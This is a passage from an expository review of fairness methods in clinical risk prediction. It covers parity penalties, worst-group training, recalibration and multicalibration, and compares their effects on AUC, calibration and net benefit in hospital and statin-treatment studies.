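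*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes a similar approach that applies an existing fairness method only to the disadvantaged group and keeps the original predictions for everyone else. Across 32 prediction tasks, the disadvantaged group did about as well as when the method was applied to everyone, and the advantaged group kept higher selection and true positive rates. The paper also warns that such methods may select more people overall, which a lender with limited funds may be unable to afford.

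A higher true positive rate does not always benefit a group. In the screening example, raising group B's rate above 40% caused more false alarms per extra case found than the clinic accepts at its 30% threshold. Requiring a rate of at least 60% would therefore not harm group A, but it would leave group B worse off by the clinic's standard. If missed cases matter more than the 30% threshold implies, the clinic should lower the threshold for both groups.

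### When to expect a gain

A developer who uses a fairness constraint to improve prediction should have evidence from outside the training data that the records misstate one group's outcomes. The best possible model must also satisfy the chosen fairness criterion when the records are correct. For equal opportunity, the bias should lower the group's recorded risks without changing their order, and there should be enough data for the constraint's benefit to outweigh the estimation error it adds. If the developer knows how the bias arose, correcting the outcome or reweighting the sample may work better and can also restore calibration.

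When the records are reliable, using a constrained model is justified if it outperforms an equally well-tuned unconstrained model on held-out data from the group it is meant to help. It remains justified until a more flexible model, or better data, can provide the same gain with less harm to the other groups.

When places are scarce, the people responsible for allocating them have to decide how much total benefit to give up for one group's gain. They can do this only if the developer reports how many people in each group would gain and how many would lose.

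## Experiments on hospital records

Researchers can use hospital databases to train a model with and without a parity penalty and compare the two within each group of patients. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah did this for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. Using some of the same records, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues then tested worst-group training and several simpler methods, which try to improve predictions for the worst-served patients without making groups equal. In both studies, the alternatives rarely outperformed a single model trained on everybody's data, but each study found exceptions.

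### Parity penalties in three databases

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

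For each outcome, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah first tuned a neural network without a penalty, trying fifty configurations and keeping the one with the lowest log-loss on validation data. They then trained the same network with a penalty for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, at ten weights from 0.001 to 10. They did not retune the network for each penalty, which may have favoured the unconstrained model. However, the inputs included the patient's age, sex, and race and ethnicity where the database recorded them, so the model could reach parity without shrinking everyone's score towards the average.

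Each penalty came in two versions. One compares mean scores, as in the earlier example of the forty patients. The other compares whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls towards zero as they move apart:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)² / 2σ²)

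The constant σ determines how quickly the similarity falls. For a group *G* and the whole population *P*,

MMD² = average *k* within *G* + average *k* within *P* − 2 · average *k* between *G* and *P*.

If the group and the population have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

During training, both versions use the logarithm of the score, so a gap between 1% and 2% counts as much as one between 20% and 40%. Suppose everyone in a group scores 20%, while half the population scores 10% and the other half 40%. The mean logarithm is the same in both, because 20% is double 10% and half of 40%, so a penalty on means would be zero. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the group, 0.691 within the population and 0.786 between the two, which gives an MMD² of 0.12. The MMD penalty would still push the two distributions together.

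The penalties for the three criteria add up these distances in the same way as they add up differences in means. Each group is compared with a population that includes it, so a large group is never very far from that population. White patients made up 54% of the Stanford cohort, so the penalty fell mainly on differences in the smaller groups.

### Readmission at Stanford

A random tenth of the patients served as the test set. For the Stanford and MIMIC-III data, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained ten models on different parts of the remaining records and averaged the results. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model performed as follows.

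| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUC | Average overestimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 points |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 points |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 points |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 points |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 points |

The model ranked Black patients much less accurately than Asian or Hispanic patients. Its calibration was better, with scores less than one percentage point too high on average in every group. For Black patients, the scores were 0.74 points too high on average, which is about an eighth of their readmission rate.

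Predicting readmission need not produce an AUC gap this large. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports that a model with no fairness constraint had AUCs between 0.683 and 0.694 for five racial and ethnic groups in a newer release of the Boston hospital data. Black patients had the highest AUC. The groups were nearly equal, but the rankings were much less accurate for Asian and Hispanic patients than for their counterparts at Stanford.

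As the weight on an equalised odds or equal opportunity penalty increased, AUC, log-loss and average precision got steadily worse in every group, with few exceptions across the 25 combinations. Average precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over thresholds as the model finds more of the cases. Calibration within groups generally worsened too.

In the readmission model, applying the equal opportunity penalty by age almost eliminated the differences in scores between age groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah measured these differences with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Summed over the age groups, it fell from 0.041 without a penalty to 0.001 at a penalty weight of 10. But AUC fell sharply in all six age groups, as one would expect if everyone's score had moved towards the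 same value.

Penalties for demographic parity harmed performance less consistently. For readmission, they sometimes left it almost unchanged when the attribute was sex or age. The theory explains why the effect could be small for sex. Stanford readmitted 4.5% of women and 5.7% of men, so a model given each patient's sex can equalise the two average scores by moving each about half a percentage point.

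The demographic parity penalty also improved predictions for Black patients. At a weight of 3.6, the second-largest of the ten, their AUC for readmission rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and their average precision from 0.15 to 0.17. This contradicts any claim that parity penalties never help a group, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The tenth of Stanford's Black patients used for testing is about 780 people, of whom about 45 would have been readmitted. With so few cases, a single AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09. The difference between two models tested on the same patients can be estimated more precisely, but the published standard deviations measure only variation between the ten trained models and omit the uncertainty from having so few patients.

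Overfitting is one possible reason for the gain. The network had 539,823 input variables and was tuned to minimise average log-loss across a population in which only 4% of patients were Black. A penalty that made extreme scores less extreme could have helped Black patients more than others, as in the earlier example of an overfitted model. This cannot be confirmed from the experiment, which had no comparison between the penalty and stronger ordinary regularisation.

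In another exception, a penalty widened the gap it was meant to close. When Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalised departures from equal opportunity between men and women in predicting readmission, the earth mover's distance rose from 0.0056 without a penalty to 0.0069 at a weight of 10, though both figures are small. Training minimised the MMD between log scores on the training patients, but the evaluation measured the earth mover's distance between ordinary scores on other patients, so one could fall while the other rose.

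### Effects on calibration and on other criteria

Equalised odds and equal opportunity penalties generally increased the calibration error within groups, while demographic parity penalties often changed it little. For the Stanford readmission model, the demographic parity penalty had little effect on calibration when patients were grouped by sex, but when they were grouped by age it had about as much effect as the other penalties.

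A penalty could also make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, even when it barely changed calibration within each group. When the outcome was death in hospital and the groups were defined by age, all the penalties had similar effects of this kind, concentrated in a few age groups. The death rate ranged from 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44 to 4.0% among those aged 75 to 89, a nearly sevenfold difference. Equalised odds and calibration conflict when incidence differs between groups.

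Satisfying one parity criterion sometimes moved the model further from satisfying another. When predicting deaths at Stanford, the equal opportunity penalty increased the violation of demographic parity for race and ethnicity, sex and age. When predicting readmission, the same type of penalty reduced the violation for age, as described above.

The AUC within a group doesn't compare patients in different groups, and those comparisons matter when a hospital has to decide whom to help first. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah therefore also measured how often a patient with the outcome in one group had a higher score than a patient without it in another. This frequency mostly fell as the penalty weight increased. In some cases the groups' frequencies moved closer together, with at least one group's rising while others fell.

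Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah warn that penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with training under an explicit constraint. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used a constrained method on records of 366,825 US discharges from outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Their models predicted which patients would leave treatment early and which would stay for more than 180 days. The method repeatedly fits a classifier to reweighted records, then changes the weights to reduce any gap in error rates above a set tolerance. The final predictor chooses at random among the classifiers from these rounds.

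Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting the records once before training and adjusting the decision thresholds afterwards. These methods narrowed some gaps, but often by raising error rates in other groups or reducing overall performance. The losses therefore do not seem limited to penalties, although some constrained method might still have done better on the Stanford data.

### Training for the worst-served group

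Unlike a parity penalty, worst-group training does not reward levelling down. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested it on five tasks. Three predicted the same outcomes as before in a slightly larger Stanford cohort of 212,140 patients. The other two predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data, for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States.

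The baseline was unconstrained training on all patients together. The first alternative was to train a separate model for each group. The second was balanced sampling, in which every training batch contains equal numbers of records from each group. The third was to train models in the ordinary way but select the one with the best log-loss or AUC in its worst-performing group.

Worst-group training changes the objective itself. Each group *k* has a weight *w_k*, and the weights add up to one. Training repeats these steps, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020:

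1. Draw a batch of patients and calculate the average log-loss ℓ_*k* in each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηℓ_*k*), where η controls how quickly the weights change, then divide by the total so that they again add up to one.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, Σ *w_k*ℓ_*k*.

The procedure shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. If it works perfectly, it finds the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible.

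However, the group with the highest loss need not be the one that the model serves worst. In the Stanford cohort, 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, as did 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave everyone the death rate for their age group would have a log-loss of 0.04 among the youngest and 0.17 among the oldest, because death is harder to predict when it is less rare. If these were the only two groups, with equal starting weights, η = 1 and constant losses, the older group's weight would rise from 50% to 53% after one step and 79% after ten.

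Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tried one version that corrects for this by subtracting the loss due to incidence alone, which would bring both groups in the example to zero. Two other versions adjust for group size. In the last version, the weights depend on 1 − AUC in each group, but the model's parameters still minimise log-loss.

Which group was worst off depended on the measure. Among racial and ethnic groups, "Other" patients had the highest death rate (2.9%, compared with 2.0% for Black patients), and groups with higher death rates mostly had higher losses. White patients had the lowest AUC, at 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Black patients and 0.84 for the remaining groups. Black patients were not clearly the worst off by either loss or AUC, although the model was more poorly calibrated for them than for patients overall.

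### Few gains over ordinary training

In predicting deaths at Stanford, the unconstrained model had an overall AUC of 0.827 and an average calibration error of 0.27 percentage points. Its AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Across age groups, it ranged from 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients to 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44. The 95% interval for the youngest group was wide, from 0.64 to 0.80, because only about 40 patients in that group died in the test data.

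The calibration error was 0.65 points for Black patients, 0.63 for the youngest and 0.68 for the oldest. For the youngest patients, the average error was almost as large as the death rate of 0.69%.

The alternatives produced only a few improvements in individual groups. The main ones were as follows, with calibration errors in percentage points.

| Method | Group | Measure | Change (95% interval) |
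|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black | Calibration error | −0.35 (−0.89 to −0.05) |
| Separate models | Ages 18 to 29 | Calibration error | −0.30 (−0.52 to −0.06) |
| Separate models | Ages 30 to 44 | Calibration error | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.16) |
| Worst-group training | Ages 75 to 89 | Calibration error | −0.37 (−0.57 to −0.05) |
| Selection by worst-group AUC | Other race or ethnicity | AUC | +0.013 (+0.003 to +0.027) |
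| Selection by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC | +0.007 (+0.0002 to +0.015) |

Balanced sampling may have roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, but the interval is also consistent with almost no change. Some of these gains could be due to chance, because the main comparison produced 234 results across six alternatives, thirteen groups and three measures. If none of the methods made a real difference, about six results would still be expected to show an improvement with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

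Some of the gains came with worse performance elsewhere. Selecting models by their worst-group AUC raised the overall calibration error. Worst-group training by age increased log-loss and calibration error and lowered AUC, particularly among younger patients. Performance worsened most with the version based on AUC and least with the version that corrects for incidence.

The case for replacing ordinary training was even weaker in the other tasks. For long stays, separate models and some forms of worst-group training improved overall calibration but not log-loss. In intensive care, the unconstrained model generally performed best for every group, although some groups were too small for precise comparisons. For readmission, no method improved on the unconstrained model. This study therefore found no counterpart to the gain for Black patients under the demographic parity penalty, but it did not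 test parity penalties.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require more patients from that group, or new variables that reduce the noise in its outcomes. This matches the theory, though they added neither in their experiment. They mostly used flexible networks and large datasets, and note that the alternatives to ordinary training might do better with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance between groups. They also caution that their results do not show that ordinary training is enough to produce an equitable model.

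### A large gain in prostate cancer

Worst-group training had a much larger effect in a study of survival after prostate surgery. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) used records of 418,968 patients from an American cancer registry to compare three neural networks. One was unconstrained, one was trained for the worst group, and one was penalised for differences between the groups' average predicted risk of death. The worst-group version also treated the whole cohort as a group, to protect overall performance.

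The calibration error below is the average difference between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points, over the follow-up period.

| Group | Patients | Unconstrained | Parity penalty | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 328,937 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Black | 55,275 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
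| Other | 8,262 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 29.3 |

Worst-group training greatly improved calibration for Black patients and also improved it for Hispanic and "Other" patients. It made calibration slightly worse for White patients and five points worse for Asian patients. The parity penalty improved calibration less for Black patients and worsened it for three of the other four groups.

Ranking changed much less. The C-index, the counterpart of AUC for survival models, is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. With worst-group training, it rose from 0.681 to 0.693 among Black patients and fell from 0.690 to 0.688 among White patients.

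The baseline model was much worse than the Stanford study's. Its survival predictions were wrong by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 0.27 points for Stanford's predictions of death. The two measures differ, but not enough to explain so large a gap. The integrated Brier score, which averages the squared error of survival predictions over time, was 0.287. Giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at every date would score about 0.25, which is better. Worst-group training left the overall score at 0.287 but reduced the score for Black patients from 0.367 to 0.197.

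The prostate model also had no access to race, whereas the Stanford model did. In the registry, Black patients had lower survival than White patients. Even among patients the baseline placed in the highest-risk quarter, Black patients had significantly lower survival than the others, so the model was underestimating their risk. Adding race as an input, or recalibrating the scores for each group, might have corrected much of this error. Do and colleagues did not compare worst-group training with either remedy. They note that adjusting scores by group after training requires knowing each patient's race when the model is used, which is not always possible.

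The difference between the studies may be due more to the choice of network than to a shortage of Black patients. Do and colleagues used one small network with fixed settings, while Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues searched for the settings that made the unconstrained model perform best. A shortage of Black patients is an unlikely explanation because the registry had almost seven times as many as the Stanford cohort.

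The testing was also less strict. Do and colleagues split the data into training and validation sets and used the validation set to decide when to stop training. They describe no separate test set, and their results list the full cohort of 418,968 patients. The improvement for Black patients is too large to dismiss as noise, but it shows only that worst-group training can repair a badly miscalibrated model, which doesn't establish that it can improve a good one.

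### Correcting calibration directly

Other recent studies improved calibration for particular groups without requiring parity in scores or error rates. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston.

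Multicalibration, one of their methods, adjusts the finished scores. It checks each group within each range of scores, such as Asian women with scores between 70% and 80%. If the average score and the observed admission rate differ by more than one percentage point, it adjusts the scores, repeating until no such difference remains in groups above a minimum size. When applied to combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, it reduced the average calibration error across these groups from 8.3 to 6.5 points at the adult hospital and from 11.1 to 8.0 at the children's hospital. Overall AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

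The other method trained models to reduce the highest false negative rate in any group while maintaining overall accuracy. Lett and colleagues chose this goal instead of equal rates across groups to avoid levelling down. The average false negative rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the adult hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. Flagging more patients can also lower this rate, so the calibration results are clearer evidence of better predictions. At the children's hospital, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

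Results for the smallest groups were very uncertain. For non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native boys, the false negative rate was 13.4% when the method treated race, ethnicity and gender separately and 10.3% when it used their combinations. Both intervals ran from zero to about 30%, and the dataset contained only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native children of either sex. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but the test compared 100 random splits of the same visits, and repeated splits cannot make up for having so few children.

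*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) used about nine million records from 1.3 million patients in Ontario to predict who would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. Recalibrating the model by fitting a single logistic regression to everyone's scores improved overall calibration but increased the differences in calibration between groups. Fitting separate regressions for people in neighbourhoods with high and low residential instability reduced those differences and barely changed the ranking within groups.

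Separate regressions for men and women produced near-equal calibration by sex but did less well by residential instability. Ghazalbash and colleagues also report results mainly as ratios of one group's calibration error to another's, which do not show whether either group gained.

### Outcomes as hospitals recorded them

All these experiments test models against the outcomes in the records. The Stanford data contain only admissions to Stanford's own hospitals, so a patient who returned to a different hospital would count as not readmitted. Suppose 8% of a group return to some hospital within thirty days, and a quarter of them go to a hospital outside Stanford's. The records would show a readmission rate of 6%, and a model that matched them would underestimate the group's risk by two percentage points on average. That is more than twice the largest average error for any racial or ethnic group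 at baseline.

If patients' choice of hospital were unrelated to their risk, missing readmissions would barely change the AUC. Patients readmitted elsewhere would make up only about 2% of those recorded as not readmitted, enough to lower an AUC of 0.78 to about 0.77. Such missing readmissions could therefore hide serious miscalibration, but they could not explain why the AUC was only 0.66 for Black patients. That would require the patients who went elsewhere to differ systematically from those who came back to Stanford.

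Length of stay also depends on more than illness. Ghazalbash and colleagues point out that patients often remain in hospital because no rehabilitation or long-term care is available. A model can predict such delays accurately and still be poor at identifying the sickest patients. Hospitals record deaths on their own wards more reliably, but in the Stanford and intensive-care data, worst-group methods seldom improved on ordinary training for predicting those deaths either.

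## Decision analysis: what parity penalties do to treatment decisions

A worse AUC or calibration error harms patients only if it changes treatment decisions. Decision analysis uses the benefits and harms of a treatment to find the risk at which treating someone becomes worthwhile, then adds up what each group gains or loses when a clinic follows a given model. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues applied it to cholesterol-lowering statins, using the records of 5.8 million Americans. Strong parity penalties left every racial and ethnic group worse off, mainly because the penalties miscalibrated the scores.

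### From benefits and harms to a threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of treating a person who would otherwise have the outcome, and *H* the harm of treating a person who would not. For somebody with risk *p*, treatment gains on average

*p* · *B* − (1 − *p*) · *H*.

This is zero at the threshold

*t* = *H* / (*B* + *H*).

In the earlier example of the hospital that phones discharged patients, a needless call does a third as much harm as a useful call does good, so the threshold is 25%. The formula does not include the patient's group, so if benefits and harms are the same in two groups, the best threshold on the true risk is also the same.

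Net benefit adds up these gains over a population and expresses them in useful treatments. Since *H*/*B* equals *t*/(1 − *t*),

net benefit = (true positives − false positives · *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of people.

The hospital's model finds nine returning patients but leads to six needless calls, each of which cancels a third of the benefit of finding one returning patient. Its net benefit is (9 − 2)/40 = 0.175, which is as good as finding 17.5 returning patients per hundred patients with no needless calls. Calling nobody gives a net benefit of zero, and calling everybody gives 0.133.

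Net benefit is usually lower in a group with a lower incidence, because fewer of its members can gain from treatment. A difference in one model's net benefit between two groups is therefore hard to interpret, and it is more informative to compare two models within the same group.

### How miscalibration moves the threshold

A clinic applies its threshold to scores, but the benefit of treatment depends on the true risk. Let *c*(*s*) be the observed risk among people with a score of *s*. If higher scores mean higher risks, a clinic that treats everyone with a score of at least *t* is in effect using a risk threshold of *c*(*t*). This equals *t* when the model is calibrated, so miscalibration at *t* unintentionally changes the clinic's risk threshold.

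The effect can be large. Suppose the average risk in a population is 11%, and a penalty has pulled every score partway towards that average. The table gives the true risk at which a clinic starts treatment if it keeps using thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

| Distance from the average that remains | True risk at a score of 7.5% | True risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 75% | 6.3% | 23% |
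| 50% | 4% | 29% |
| 25% | Clinic treats everyone | 47% |

Shrinkage makes the clinic treat too many people when the treatment threshold is below the average risk, and too few when it is above. The AUC is the same in all four rows.

A clinic that knows the curve *c* can undo the shift by setting its threshold to the score at which the observed risk equals *t*. Pfohl and colleagues call the net benefit at this adjusted threshold calibrated net benefit. It separates miscalibration, which a change of threshold can correct for, from the loss of information about who is at higher risk, which remains after the change.

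The second hospital model in the earlier example gave scores of 50% and 30% to patients whose true risks were 60% and 20%. Both scores exceed the 25% threshold, so the nurse has to call everyone. This lowers net benefit from the calibrated model's 0.233 to 0.200 in group 1, and from 0.117 to 0.067 in group 2. Raising the threshold on the score to 40% restores the calibrated model's decisions, so the two models have the same calibrated net benefit.

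### Putting a value on a statin

American guidelines recommend that doctors consider a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 7.5%, and a more intensive dose if it is at least 20%. A statin prevents only some of these events, so the calculation must include the fraction ρ by which it reduces a person's risk. If the drug's harms are the same for everyone, treating a patient with risk *p* is worthwhile when ρ*p* exceeds the harm, measured in cardiovascular events. A doctor who chooses the threshold *t* must therefore regard the harm as equal to ρ*t* events.

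Pfohl and colleagues estimated ρ from evidence on cholesterol. Trials suggest that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L reduces cardiovascular risk by 22%. A moderate dose lowers LDL by about 43%, and the average level in the cohort was 3.01 mmol/L, so the expected fall is 1.29 mmol/L. This gives

ρ = 1 − 0.78^1.29 = 27.5%.

Among 1,000 people with a risk of exactly 7.5%, 75 would have an event without treatment, and statins would prevent about 21 of those. A treatment threshold of 7.5% therefore implies that the harms of treating 1,000 people are as bad as 21 events. A threshold of 20% implies that those harms are as bad as 55 events.

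With these assumptions, their formula for net benefit simplifies to

net benefit = ρ × share of people treated × (average untreated risk of those people − *t*).

If doctors treat 60% of a group and those patients have an average risk of 15%, the net benefit at the 7.5% threshold is 0.275 × 0.60 × 0.075 = 0.012. This is equivalent to avoiding 12 events per 1,000 people after subtracting the harms of treatment.

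The thresholds rest partly on judgment. The committee that chose 7.5% in 2013 compared how many patients must take the drug to prevent one cardiovascular event with how many must take it for one extra person to develop diabetes. If the committee had given a new case of diabetes the same weight as a cardiovascular event, the threshold for a moderate dose would have been about 2.5%. It chose the higher figure by consensus, without stating how it weighed the two outcomes.

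### 5.8 million insured Americans

The cohort came from Optum's insurance claims and contained 3,253,609 women and 2,549,256 men aged 40 to 75. None had a record of cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. The estimated ten-year incidence of heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease was 8.3% among Asian patients, 10.4% among Hispanic patients, 11.0% among White patients, 11.5% among patients recorded as "Other" and 13.6% among Black patients.

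For about 82% of the cohort, the ten-year outcome was unknown because the person had left the insurer, died or started a statin. To compensate, Pfohl and colleagues gave more weight to people whose outcomes they could observe. Somebody with a one-in-five chance of remaining under observation counted as five people. This weighting works if people who drop out have the same risk as people with similar records who stay. That assumption is doubtful for those who started a statin, since doctors may have prescribed it because of risks that insurance claims do not record. Every model used the same kind of weights, so comparisons between models should be more reliable than the estimates of absolute risk.

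The baseline model was trained on everyone's data without fairness constraints, with settings chosen to give the lowest log-loss. The first experiment compared it with separate models for each group, models penalised for differences between groups in AUC or log-loss, and models trained to improve performance on the worst-performing group. The groups included men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

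The baseline usually had the highest AUC in every group. Separate models came close in some of the larger groups, while the penalties and worst-group training typically did much worse. Several alternatives improved calibration for some groups, so separate models and AUC-based worst-group training sometimes produced small gains in net benefit. Once Pfohl and colleagues corrected the thresholds for miscalibration, none of the alternatives outperformed the baseline for any group. The gains had come entirely from better calibration near the threshold, which a developer could have obtained by recalibrating the baseline.

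### What the equalised odds penalty did

The second experiment penalised violations of equalised odds across combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. The penalty used the maximum mean discrepancy described in the previous section, with five weights between 0.01 and 10.

| | Weights of 0.01 and 0.056 | Weights of 1.78 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Slightly lower in every group | Lower still, though the fall was modest |
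| Calibration | Better | Worse in every group |
| Log-loss | Little or no change | Worse in every group |
| Net benefit at 7.5% and 20% | Little or no loss, possibly a gain at 20% | Clear loss in every group |
| Net benefit after correcting thresholds | No better than the baseline | No better than the baseline |

The baseline overestimated risk in every group, so a slight penalty improved calibration by making the scores less extreme. As with the overfitted model described earlier, this improvement does not depend on equality between groups, and recalibration could achieve it without lowering the AUC.

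Strong penalties made true and false positive rates nearly equal across groups, as intended, but they also moved the scores close to the average incidence. The scores therefore overestimated risk for people below the average and underestimated it for people above it. At both thresholds, the resulting change in the actual risk at which people were treated reduced net benefit more than the loss of AUC did, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the larger problem.

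Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit but undid equalised odds. Error rates at the corrected thresholds varied between groups at least as much as they had without any penalty.

The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, with incidences of 10% and 20%, helps explain why. Treating everyone with a high score satisfies equalised odds, but a high score means a risk of 31% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the right treatment threshold is 35%, treating high scorers in the first group finds 40 cases and causes 90 false alarms, for a net loss equivalent to 8.5 cases. The doctor should therefore treat high scorers only in the second group. This removes the first group's loss and leaves the second group's net benefit unchanged, but it violates equalised odds because the true positive rates are now zero and 40%.

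Pfohl and colleagues tuned the baseline but fixed the network's settings for the penalised models, which may have held those models back. They also estimated the calibration curves on the same test data they used to measure calibrated net benefit, so the corrected figures are too high for every model. This bias should be small, because each curve had only two parameters and the test set contained a quarter of the cohort.

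The net benefits are also calculations. No patient started or avoided a statin because of these models, and doctors do not follow a threshold mechanically.

### The same decision under the guidelines

Several members of the Stanford team had also studied the statin decision in 25,619 people from six long-running American cohort studies. The data were an updated version of those used to build the official American risk calculator. The researchers compared an unconstrained logistic regression with two modified versions. One recalibrated the scores separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men. The other penalised unequal error rates at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds.

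They measured the true risk at each threshold directly.

| Model | True risk at a score of 7.5% | True risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the penalised model, a doctor who followed the guidelines would start considering statins at a risk of about 4%, and would not reach the threshold for intensive treatment until the risk was about 44%. The second figure is uncertain, but its whole 95% interval, from 33% to 54%, is far above 20%. The penalty barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.827 to 0.822, and it reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates across groups at the lower threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. An evaluation based on AUC and error rates would therefore have made this model look like an improvement.

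Recalibration by group had the opposite effect on error rates, raising the standard deviation of false negative rates across groups from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. But it brought the 7.5% threshold close to its intended meaning in every group.

Recalibration was less successful at the higher threshold. For Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to a true risk of 16.7% before recalibration and 27.1% after it. This error does not show in the overall figure of 20.0%. Only 2,562 people were available for fitting the corrections, and few of them had high risks. Even a simple correction can make predictions worse if a developer fits it to too few people.

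### Recalibrating each group

Risk scores that doctors already use can have this fault even without a fairness penalty. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White Americans and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black Americans (Chakradeo, Huynh et al., 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). A doctor who applied one threshold to everyone's score would therefore offer prevention to White patients at a lower true risk than to Black patients.

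The simplest remedy is to fit a new curve in each group:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score.

The constant *a* raises or lowers all the scores, and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Developers call this method Platt scaling when they apply it to a classifier's output. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data. It can fit any curve on which risk never falls as the score rises, and the fitted curve usually rises in steps.

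Neither method can correct a poor ranking. In the earlier screening example, the net benefit at the 30% threshold was equivalent to finding 121 cases per 1,000 people in group A but only 7 per 1,000 in group B. Recalibration would not raise group B's figure, because the scores were already calibrated in both groups.

### Multicalibration

Patients belong to several groups at once. Correcting the scores for women and then for Black patients can upset the first correction, and neither may be right for Black women. Multicalibration, which Lett and colleagues applied to emergency admissions, requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Let *h*(*X*) be 1 for a member of the group and 0 for anyone else. The condition is

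E[*h*(*X*) · (*Y* − *f*(*X*)) | *f*(*X*) = *v*] ≈ 0 for every group *h* and every score *v*.

The method comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which argues that this protection can be achieved with little loss of usefulness. The original algorithm corrects predictions for one group and one range of scores at a time.

Each correction reduces squared error on the data the algorithm uses. If a share *w* of the population has the same score and it is wrong by *d*, moving that score to the set's observed risk lowers squared error by *w* · *d*². For 2% of the population with scores ten points too low, the reduction is 0.0002. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same guarantee for any proper loss. A parity penalty has no such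 guarantee, because it trades a higher loss for a smaller difference between groups.

Every correction uses up data, and a correction based on a handful of patients may be noise, so it may not improve predictions for new patients. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether multicalibration was worthwhile despite these drawbacks. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models of tabular data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. If an algorithm needed fresh data for its corrections, they took those data out of the training set, as a hospital with limited records would have to.

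The table gives their results for an American medical expenditure survey of about 10,000 people. The error is the calibration error in the worst group, in percentage points.

| Model | Error, no correction | Error, isotonic regression | Error, original multicalibration algorithm | Accuracy before and after multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 86.4%, 83.5% |
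| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 86.3%, 83.5% |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 86.6%, 83.5% |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 85.0%, 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 85.7%, 83.5% |
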